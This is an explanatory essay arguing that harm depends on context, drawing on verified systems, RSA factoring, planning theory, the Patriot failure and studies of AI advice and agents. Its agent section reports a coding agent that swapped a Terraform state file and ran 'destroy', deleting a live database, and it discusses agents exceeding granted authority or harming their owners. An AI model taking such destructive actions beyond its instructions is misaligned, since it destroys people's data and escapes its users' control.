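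How much tests can establish depends on the task. A sorting routine only compares numbers, so testers can cover every ordering of a short list. For another task, reading numbers stored in a compact format, Mankowitz and colleagues judged correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human version, but results on those 80 inputs alone don't show how it would behave on uncommon inputs.

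### Bugs at the edge of verified systems

A proof can cover every input, which no set of tests can do for a large program. Engineers have used proofs to build some very dependable software, including distributed systems, in which several computers hold copies of the same data and answer users as if they were one machine. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late or out of order and computers can crash.

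*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose makers had proved them correct with the help of a computer. The researchers read the code, tested the running systems with disrupted networks and files, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

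Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the tools that check the proofs, and two were in specifications. These parts were typically only a few hundred lines of code. The common cause was that the proved part's surroundings did not provide what it needed.

Verdi's server, for example, read each request from the network as though it would arrive in one piece. Networks often deliver a message in several pieces, and when that happened the server tried to interpret an incomplete request and crashed.

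Chapar's proof concerned algorithms designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed an example in which a duplicated message causes an error. One user stores the word "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads the request and stores "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivers the message that stored "NA" again, and a server that has already processed it puts "NA" back. A third user connected to that server now sees the reply but not the request it answers, the kind of inconsistency that Chapar's proof was meant to rule out.

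The precondition φ in the formula for certificates was false, so the proof guaranteed nothing about the result. The same code would not have produced this inconsistency on a network that never repeated a message.

The other two kinds of bug affected what the proofs established. IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make it act twice without violating anything its makers had proved. Two of the faults in the tools could make them approve incorrect programs, so a valid-looking certificate would not show that a program was correct.

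The proofs were still useful. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed known bugs in mature, unverified distributed systems and found many in the protocols. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. Proof had made the most difficult part reliable and confined the remaining bugs to a small area that people could test. The team built a testing tool for that area, which can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The sample was small, and the systems were research prototypes. The researchers also concentrated on the code and specifications, so they may have undercounted bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

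The same boundary matters for programs that people or AI systems write from a formally checked design. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification of its core, and many programmers have written their own versions. In a 2026 blog post that discussed bugs in such versions, Antithesis, which sells software testing, argued that finished code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever wrote it, whether a person or a language model. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and these programs, unlike Verdi, had no proof of their own. Still, the argument is consistent with what Fonseca and colleagues found. A checked design doesn't specify how a program should handle anything outside it, so whoever writes the program has to decide.

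### The factoring of RSA-896

In every case so far, something malfunctioned when the surroundings changed. A program can also cause harm while doing exactly what its user wants, because of what other people rely on.

RSA is a widely used method for encrypting and signing messages. The owner of an RSA key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N = p × q. Anyone can use N and a second published number to encrypt a message to the owner or check the owner's signature. Only someone who knows p and q can read the message or make the signature. Computers can multiply two primes almost instantly, but recovering p and q from N takes far longer, and the time grows quickly with the length of N.

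Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored the number RSA-896 with the AI system Claude on September 19, 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, each 135 digits long. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the computation ran on idle graphics processors and set the second public record in 16 days. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* attributes the year's records to faster engineering of a known method rather than a mathematical breakthrough.

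Anyone can confirm this factorization of RSA-896, an 896-bit number, by multiplying the two primes and comparing the product with the original. The result was harmless because RSA-896 was set as a public challenge and protected nobody's messages or money. If a bank had been using the same number to sign its software, the primes would have let a thief forge the bank's signature, even though the program, the primes and the multiplication that confirms them would have been identical.

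Keys in real use are longer, but some aren't much longer. The best known factoring method for numbers of this size takes a time that grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

*Is RSA broken?* estimates that, by this rule, a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. By the same rule, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard. Both figures are rough because the rule ignores practical matters such as memory. In a September blog post, *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) considers it possible that a government or another organisation with many computers could factor a 1,024-bit key. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents from Google DeepMind made attacks on such keys cheaper in November.

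Websites gave up 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, but some older equipment and email systems still have them. The danger from a program that can factor these keys therefore depends on how many are still in use and what they protect.

A hobby project from September 2026 shows how much this can change over time. McPherrin attacked a 512-bit key that had belonged to E-Certify, a Canadian certificate authority, which is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. The Netscape browser began to trust the key in March 1999, and anyone who factored it then could have impersonated any website to the browser's users. This was a real possibility, since researchers factored another 512-bit number later that year.

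The key and its prime factors hadn't changed since 1999, but Netscape removed the key in 2002. When McPherrin factored it on a home computer in 2026, nobody was relying on it, so the attack hurt no one.

Some attacks are harmless because nobody relies on their targets yet. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing the HAWK attack before companies adopt the scheme gives them a reason to choose another one, but publishing it could have exposed them if they had already adopted HAWK.

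The usual remedy for a weak key is to replace it, but owners can be very slow to do so. Between 2006 and 2008, a fault in the Debian operating system made computers generate keys from a set so small that anyone can reproduce it. *A 2008 Debian Crypto Bug Still Lets Anyone Forge Email* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 scan of the million most popular internet domains, which found 96 still signing their email with such keys. The number had fallen only from 101, although a researcher had emailed most of the affected operators beforehand. Those keys are weak because of bad random numbers, not because they are short, but the delay suggests that some 1,024-bit keys will also stay in use long after they become easy to factor.

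## What happens when a sound plan is carried out under changed conditions?

A plan, like a program, can be correct and still do harm if someone carries it out in a situation different from the one its author had in mind. This dependence on the situation is easier to see in plans than in programs, because AI planning software requires people to write down much of what a plan depends on.

### What makes a plan valid

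Planning software needs a starting state, a model of the available actions and a goal. The model lists each action's preconditions, which must be true before someone takes the action, and its effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a study of plans written by language models, gives the textbook definition. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions have produced. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. For a plan of n actions, numbered from 0, this means:

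pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ for every action aᵢ, and G ⊆ sₙ

Here sᵢ is the set of facts true just before action aᵢ, pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts the action needs, G is the goal and sₙ is the final state.

Suppose a maintenance crew asks an oracle for a plan to open a hot-water pipe for repair. At the start, the valve is open and the pipe is full.

| Step | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the valve | Valve open | Valve closed |
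| 2. Drain the pipe | Valve closed | Pipe empty |
| 3. Unbolt the pipe | Valve closed and pipe empty | Pipe open |

This plan is valid, and a program called a plan validator can confirm it. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator that its makers proved correct with the help of a computer. *Actions You Can Handle* (2021) goes further and turns the validity of each plan into a proof that a computer can check. The statement it proves has this form:

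Γ ⊢ plan : world ⇝ goal

The proof shows that, given the action descriptions Γ, the plan leads from the state "world" to the goal. But "world" is only the user's description. If a colleague reopens the valve after step 2, the pipe refills and step 3 scalds whoever is holding the wrench. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the case in which nobody touches the valve.

A valid plan can also do harm when all its preconditions hold. *Actions You Can Handle* notes that people may execute a plan in a larger state than the one the plan describes. If the pipe also heats a hospital ward that appears in neither the action descriptions nor the goal, the crew could follow every step, reach the goal and still leave the patients cold.

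### How the odds fall with length

A long plan gives conditions more chances to change. Suppose each step's precondition has a 98% chance of still holding when its turn comes, and the steps are independent of each other. The chance that all n preconditions hold is then 0.98ⁿ:

- 10 steps: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%
- 50 steps: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

For the 50-step plan to do as well as the 10-step plan, each precondition would need to hold about 99.6% of the time.

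Steps often aren't independent, though, because several may rely on the same fact. If all 50 steps need one network connection, and that connection works throughout the plan 98% of the time, the plan survives 98% of the time. Without independence, if each step survives 98% of the time, a 10-step plan could survive anywhere from 80% to 98% of the time, and a 50-step plan anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Shared conditions make a single plan more likely to work, but they also make failures spread. In October 2025 the address record for a database service run by the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) went blank. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* lists the other services that failed as a result, including those that start new computers, handle phone calls and let customers sign in. A backup plan that needed any of these would have failed with the original plan,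 just as Ariane 5's standby computer failed along with the active one.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A plan can rely on conditions that are missing from its list of preconditions. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system relied on crews not running it for days without a restart. The US General Accounting Office report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the designers expected the system to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to operate for only a few hours in one place. During the Gulf War, the Army instead kept Patriots in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

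On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

After detecting a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where it would be next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. Binary numbers cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel works out that the stored value was too small by a factor of 1 − 2⁻²⁰. The error can be checked as follows:

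1. Each tick of the clock lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.0000000954 seconds.
2. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times.
3. The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO put a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, so it would travel about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion because, according to GAO, the system would lose its target after about 20 hours, when the shift was only 137 metres.

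The rounding error alone doesn't explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the errors cancel if both pulse times are wrong by almost the same amount. Skeel found that engineers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted the software for Scuds, but not everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. This defect did little damage in the short runs the designers expected.

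Restarting the system fixed the problem by setting its clock back to zero, and took only 60 to 90 seconds. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. GAO reports that officials assumed other crews did not run their systems that long. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

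An accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, but the battery never fired at this one.

### The gap between check and use

Even when someone checks a condition, it can change before anyone acts on it. Engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

The AWS outage began with a gap between checking a plan and applying it. One program at AWS writes plans for directing traffic to the database service, and three copies of another program apply them. Before a copy applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place. On October 19, one copy ran unusually slowly after making this check. By the time it reached the service's main address, a second copy had applied a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up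 routine then deleted the old plan, which left the service with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the address record by hand.

AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, often face this problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later act on the assumption that it hadn't changed.

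The gap can be long because a language model needs time to decide what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 web-browsing agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was working. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it.

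All 10 agents failed when prices or stock levels changed, because the intended button was still there but pressing it was no longer the right action. Three still worked when a page's layout changed, because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a check immediately before each action, which stopped the action if the page had changed. The check prevented every failure in the 14 cases, each repeated 10 times, and cut the time in which the page could change unnoticed from about 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. Some delay remains because browsers don't let an agent freeze a page while it checks and acts. Telling the agent to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

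### A deleted database

On February 26, 2026, an AI agent deleted an online course platform's database after working from the wrong list of what it was allowed to delete. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who ran the platform, gives the details in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using the AI coding tool Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes computers and databases in the cloud. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it manages. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates.

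Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. He then copied the old files to the new computer so that the agent could compare them. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then decided that the cleanest way to remove the duplicates was Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything listed in the state file.

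Grigorev let the command run because it seemed reasonable for Terraform to remove the duplicates it had created. That reasoning would have been right for the earlier state file, but with the later one, the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS found another copy and restored it about 24 hours later.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev also blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He has since stopped agents from running Terraform commands, which would help even if the next plan were wrong for a different reason.

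An agent that only gives advice can also be misled by outdated information. Amazon acknowledged that one of its website outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one engineer's error spread too widely. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, noted that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. The advice, the engineer's trust in it and the missing safeguard could all have contributed.

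### Monitoring and replanning

The usual remedy is to check before each step whether the remaining steps are still valid from the current state. If they aren't, the person or program carrying out the plan makes a new one that starts from that state. In the pipe example, a worker would test the valve and the pipe just before unbolting anything, discover the hot water, and go back to step 1.

Noticing a change helps only if it alters what happens next. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave three leading AI models 40 questions to answer from a set of files. After a model had read a relevant file, the researchers changed the file so that the correct answer was different. The models then answered between 15 and 24 questions correctly, compared with all 40 when nothing changed. Notifying them that the file had been modified raised the range to between 23 and 31. All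 three models answered all 40 correctly when software detected the change and either corrected the old text or removed it and made the model read the file again.

People sometimes avoid monitoring because of its drawbacks. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the U.S. Army learned from their data that the range gate was shifting.

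A monitor that reacts to every change will also stop many actions that are still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 16 kinds of operation on computer systems, such as deleting a file or giving someone access. The study paired changes that made an action unsafe with changes that didn't matter. For example, before an agent puts a tested copy of some data into use, the copy might fail a new test, or someone might merely update its audit record.

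The researchers forced each change into the gap between check and use. With no check at all, 45.5% of actions had unsafe results. A check followed by a separate action did no better, because the change came after the check. They then tried three guards that check and act in a single operation:

| The guard blocks an action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
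| Anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A listed safety condition is false | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the guards let an unsafe action through in these trials. The guard with a list of safety conditions did much better than the others here because it blocked only the actions that had become unsafe. But when Zheng and colleagues tested it against five hazards not on its list, it missed all five.

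A monitor of this kind checks only the conditions that someone thought to list. The crew's monitor would detect a reopened valve but not the cold hospital ward. Adding the ward to the list would fix that omission, and writing the list into a contract would at least let the crew see what the plan assumes, but neither would reveal what else was missing from the list.

### Plans as resources

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that no set of instructions can settle in advance what its user should do, because the context that gives an instruction its meaning is open-ended. Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she studied how people communicate with machines. She saw a plan as a resource that people draw on as they respond to each situation, not as a program that controls what they do. *Planer og situert handling* (Svein, 2023),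 a set of lecture notes, quotes her comparison of a plan to a map, which does not control where the traveller goes.

As a description of people, this explains why they can often safely use a plan that leaves out a great deal. A worker who hears water running in a pipe that should be empty will probably put down the wrench, even though no step says to listen for water.

Software can follow a plan much more literally. The slow program at AWS checked for newer plans only once, so it could not detect that many existed by the time it applied its old one.

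AI agents fall somewhere between that program and the worker. They can interpret a situation that nobody described in advance, but only from what they can observe. An agent directing the repair would need a microphone or a pressure gauge to detect the water. It would also have to act on the reading, but the models Liu and colleagues tested often kept their old answer even after being notified that the file had changed.

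## Could any property of the artifact alone capture these harms?

A thalidomide tablet can help a man with myeloma but damage an embryo. Guidance software that flew safely in Ariane 4 destroyed an Ariane 5. A short argument shows that no single verdict on such an artifact can be right in both settings. People who want an unconditional certificate can try to avoid this conclusion by averaging over contexts or by asking for something more informative than a verdict.

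### The argument

Let A be the set of artifacts and C the set of contexts. The *harm relation*, H, is the set of pairs (a, c) for which artifact a does harm in context c. A yes-or-no property of the artifact alone is a rule P that takes an artifact and returns either "harmful" or "harmless". The context is not an input to P, so P gives the same answer wherever people use the artifact. P matches H if, for every a and every c:

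P(a) = harmful if and only if (a, c) ∈ H

Now suppose that one artifact, a, does harm in context c₁ and none in context c₂.

1. Since (a, c₁) is in H, P(a) must be "harmful".
2. Since (a, c₂) is not in H, P(a) must be "harmless".
3. P(a) cannot be both, so P does not match H.

How P works makes no difference. With a faster computer, a better model of chemistry or a longer certificate, P would still give one answer for an artifact that is harmful in some uses and harmless in others.

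*SameFact* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, has the same structure. It contains 300 pairs of situations. The task, the earlier observations and the proposed action are identical within each pair, but exactly one fact differs, which makes the action safe in one case and unsafe in the other. A checker that used only the proposed action would have to give both cases the same verdict, so it would get exactly 300 of the 600 cases right, the score expected from random guessing.

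The argument assumes that "does harm in this context" has a definite meaning, and philosophers disagree about what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a formal yes-or-no definition, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extended to amounts of harm. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than a default, meaning what that person could reasonably expect, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. The amount of harm is:

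min(value of the default, value of the alternative) − value of the actual outcome

If the formula gives a negative result, the harm is zero. In one example, a customer owes a restaurant $100, the customary tip is 20%, and a $20 tip is worth 0.20 to the waiter. If the customer has only $5 and leaves all of it, the waiter suffers no harm, because no better tip was possible. If the customer has $30 and leaves $5, the harm is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The harm differs even though the tip is the same, so this definition also needs the context as an input. It needs a default too, here the customary tip, which is another fact from outside the artifact.

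A designer who cannot have a rule that is always right might settle for one that never approves a harmful use. Because such a rule judges the artifact alone, it can approve only artifacts that are harmless in every context. Even the most permissive version, which approves all of those, is far too strict. It rejects thalidomide, botulinum toxin, kitchen knives and ordinary emails that ask the reader to click on a link. Rejecting an artifact loses little if it is harmful in nearly all contexts, and some guarantees do hold in every context, but they are weaker than a guarantee of harmlessness.

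### A worked table

Suppose the oracle proposes three sedatives, and a regulator considers four contexts in which people might take them. The molecules are invented.

| Molecule | Adult, normal dose | Pregnant patient, normal dose | Adult taking a second drug | Poisoner giving a large dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| B | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| C | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |

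Four of the table's 12 combinations are harmful. The regulator makes a wrong approval when it allows a harmful combination, and a wrong rejection when it forbids a harmless one, which leaves a patient without sleep they could have had safely.

A strict regulator approves a molecule only if it is harmless in all four contexts. None of the three molecules passes, so the regulator makes no wrong approvals but eight wrong rejections. A lenient regulator approves any molecule that is harmless in at least one context. All three pass, which gives four wrong approvals and no wrong rejections. A regulator could also approve molecules harmless in most contexts, which would allow A and C but not B.

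| Rule | Approves | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless in every context | None | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless in at least one context | A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless in most contexts | A, C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Any rule based on the molecule alone makes at least four mistakes. Approving a molecule is a mistake in every context where it is harmful, and rejecting it is a mistake in every context where it is harmless. Even the best choice for each molecule makes one mistake for A, two for B and one for C. A regulator who also knew which column applied would make no mistakes, without knowing any more chemistry.

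### How often verdicts change with context

A single artifact whose harm varies with its use is enough for the argument. How common such artifacts are is a separate question, and much of the recent evidence on it comes from language models. Their advice is also an artifact, since it is a text that someone may act on.

*CASE-Bench* (2025) tested how much people's judgements of safety depend on context. The Stanford AIMS Lab's data page for *CASE-Bench* lists 450 requests to a language model, each paired with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001). But the researchers wrote the contexts to be safe or unsafe, so the result does not show how often everyday contexts differ so sharply.

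Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, everyday questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several difficulties at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little support from others. Another language model, o3, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile.

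For highly vulnerable clients, the score for identical advice fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For clients of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell from 5 to 4, and the score for financial advice stayed about the same. For the least vulnerable clients, the advice scored 5 or 6, so the score for a generic user was if anything too cautious. Like the regulator's rules, a score that ignores the client can therefore err in either direction.

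Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could remedy this by mentioning their circumstances, adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For highly vulnerable clients the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the scores with and without the profile. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists of five were nearly the same.

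The rater in this study was a language model, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against human experts' scores. It might mark down almost any advice after reading a profile full of misfortunes, or it might react too little to the profile. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as judges of whether requests were safe. In one set of tests, they changed the definition of "unsafe" in ways that should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. The judges did use extra information when it explained slang or events they did not know. In Kempermann and colleagues' study, the drop for vulnerable clients appeared for all three models and both subjects, so its direction is more trustworthy than its exact size.

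Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A language model again rated the answers, first from the current conversation alone. Roughly one conversation in five contained an answer that scored 3 or lower. When the model was also given what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had first been rated safe were unsafe for the person asking.

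Risk ratings for fitness advice changed the most. It was among the safest kinds of advice when rated in isolation, but among the riskiest once the rater knew about users' medical conditions. Heavy lifting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but may be dangerous for someone who has had surgery. The scores measure risk, not recorded injuries, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella do not claim their volunteers represent the four countries. But the volunteers were real users asking their own questions, so one objection to the earlier study's imaginary clients does not apply here.

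*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-playing AI companions, reports that the same companion can pose different kinds and levels of risk to users with different psychological vulnerabilities. While using the companion, vulnerable users had lower and less stable emotions than healthy users. That comparison is weaker evidence, because vulnerable users might feel this way whatever they were doing.

### Permission as part of the context

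A reader can often see at least some of the danger in a piece of advice. But when an AI agent deletes a record or moves money, the harm may depend on whether the person in charge allowed it, which isn't part of the action itself.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make this the basis of a general argument. Write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses, and G for the authority that the user granted. The action stays within its limits if:

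auth(a) ⊆ G

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent uses a tool that can access the user's whole account. The agent has exceeded its authority if the user granted access only to the folder, but not if the user granted access to the account. The command is the same in both cases, so Li and Zhao conclude that "no function of the output can decide" whether the agent exceeded its authority. This is the same argument as the one about H, with the context reduced to the single fact G.

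They apply this point to the usual way of testing agents, which records whether an agent refused a harmful request and carried out a harmless one. Two agents could both finish the folder task, one with a tool limited to the folder and the other with a tool that reaches the whole account. Both would get the same score, although only the first kept to what the user allowed.

Li and Zhao also argue that training cannot make a model respect G, because G is missing from the text that the model reads. This part of their argument is weaker, because a user can write the permission into the instructions, where the model can read it. Stating the permission precisely enough for an open-ended task is hard, and Li and Zhao list this as an unsolved problem. Even a perfect statement of G would be information about the context, so no one could tell from the action alone whether it was harmful.

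Li and Zhao hold that text differs from action because the harm in toxic language, leaked secrets or disinformation lies in the output alone, whoever asked for it. The studies of advice are evidence against this distinction, since the same words scored 5 for one reader and 3 for another. A leaked password also does harm only while it still opens an account. Some texts may be harmful in almost every context, but that would not show a general difference between texts and actions, because the harm would still depend on context.

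Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, consider agents that harm their own owner, the organisation that put them to work. Forwarding an email to an outside address is harmless if the owner trusts that address and harmful if the owner does not. With x for the action and O₁ and O₂ for two owners, their formal statement is:

There are x, O₁ and O₂ such that Harmful(x, O₁) and not Harmful(x, O₂)

From this they derive the proposition that a yes-or-no classifier will miss some harm to owners if it sees the content of an action but not what the owner possesses, whom the owner trusts or what the owner has authorised. As worded, this is slightly too strong, because a classifier that blocked every action would miss no harm, though it would also stop owners from sending emails to people they trust. Such a classifier must therefore either miss some harmful actions or block some harmless ones, as the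 regulator did with the three sedatives.

Zhang and Jiang also measured the effect of removing context. With full context, a general-purpose language model detected 62.7% of cases in a set about ordinary crime and 59.3% in a set about harm to owners, a ratio of 1.06. Without the context, the ratio was 3.60. The set about owners contained only 27 cases, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that judging harm to owners depends more on context than recognising ordinary crime does.

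### Expected harm

If no single verdict fits every context, an average might still give a useful summary. A few harmful uses might not matter much if they were rare enough. The expected harm of an artifact a is:

E(a) = Σ p(c | a) × h(a, c)

Here h(a, c) is the harm a does in context c, p(c | a) is the probability that someone who uses a does so in context c, and Σ means the sum over all contexts. E(a) is not a property of the artifact alone, even though it is a single number for each artifact, because it depends on how likely each context is, which is a fact about the world.

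Suppose a sedative does 2 units of harm per use through side effects in ordinary use, and 1,000 units when someone uses it to poison a person. If 0.1% of uses are hostile, they contribute 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit to the average harm per use. If the hostile share rises to 5%, that contribution rises to 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. The expected harm from hostile use is then fifty times higher, although the molecule is the same.

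| Share of hostile uses | From hostile use | From ordinary use | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 1.9 | 51.9 |

A certificate stating that expected harm was below 10 units would have been true at first but false later. Discovering the change would require studying the people who were buying the molecule, because testing the molecule again would not reveal it.

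The probabilities also depend on the artifact, which is why the formula uses p(c | a) rather than p(c). People who want to do harm choose tools that suit them. Suppose a country has two sedatives, only one of which can kill in overdose, and 10,000 buyers, of whom 10 are poisoners. Poisoners make up 0.1% of buyers nationally, but all 10 will choose the lethal drug. If the other buyers split evenly, poisoners make up about 0.2% of the lethal drug's buyers and none of the other's. A regulator who applied the national figure to both drugs would underestimate the lethal drug's danger by half and attribute to the other a danger it doesn't have.

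An estimate made before a drug goes on sale may therefore be wrong even if it correctly counts the poisoners in the country. The regulator also needs to know how attractive the new drug is to them compared with everything else they could use, which can change whenever another product enters or leaves the market.

Evaluators of AI models meet the same difficulty. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of harmful request by how common such requests are in real conversations. For one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, the tests showed refusal rates of 97.8% for requests about self-harm and 95.1% for hateful or toxic content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of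 requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hateful or toxic content. The calculation is:

- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011, or about 1 request in 91,000
- hateful or toxic content: 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.000069, or about 1 request in 15,000

The estimated frequencies differ about sixfold, even though the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. The estimates combine tests of the model with records of what people ask. They are more informative than refusal rates alone, but they apply only to users who resemble the people in those records.

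People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about what to average. Beckers and colleagues discuss two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, yet doctors systematically prefer the first.

If harm means leaving a patient worse off than with no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this standard, a doctor who treated no one would also harm no one. They compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default, which gives 16% for the first treatment and 20% for the second. The two calculations use the same drugs and patients and differ only in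 the standard of comparison.

An average also does not show who suffers the harm. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The victims are random under one policy, but under the other they all belong to one poor minority. The expected harm is equal, but most people would not find the policies equally acceptable.

### The harm profile

Someone who still wants an artifact-only property can stop asking for one verdict or one number and ask for the artifact's whole row in the table. This row, extended to every possible context, is the artifact's *harm profile*. For an artifact a, it is a function of the context:

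h_a(c) = harm if (a, c) ∈ H, and no harm otherwise

In the worked table, the profile of molecule A is "no harm, harm, no harm, no harm". Each column describes everything outside the molecule, so the molecule and the laws of nature determine the row. A perfect copy of A would have the same row, whoever owned it. In this sense the profile is a property of the artifact. The argument about H does not refute this, because it rules out only a single yes or no that is right in every context, and the profile has a separate entry for each context.

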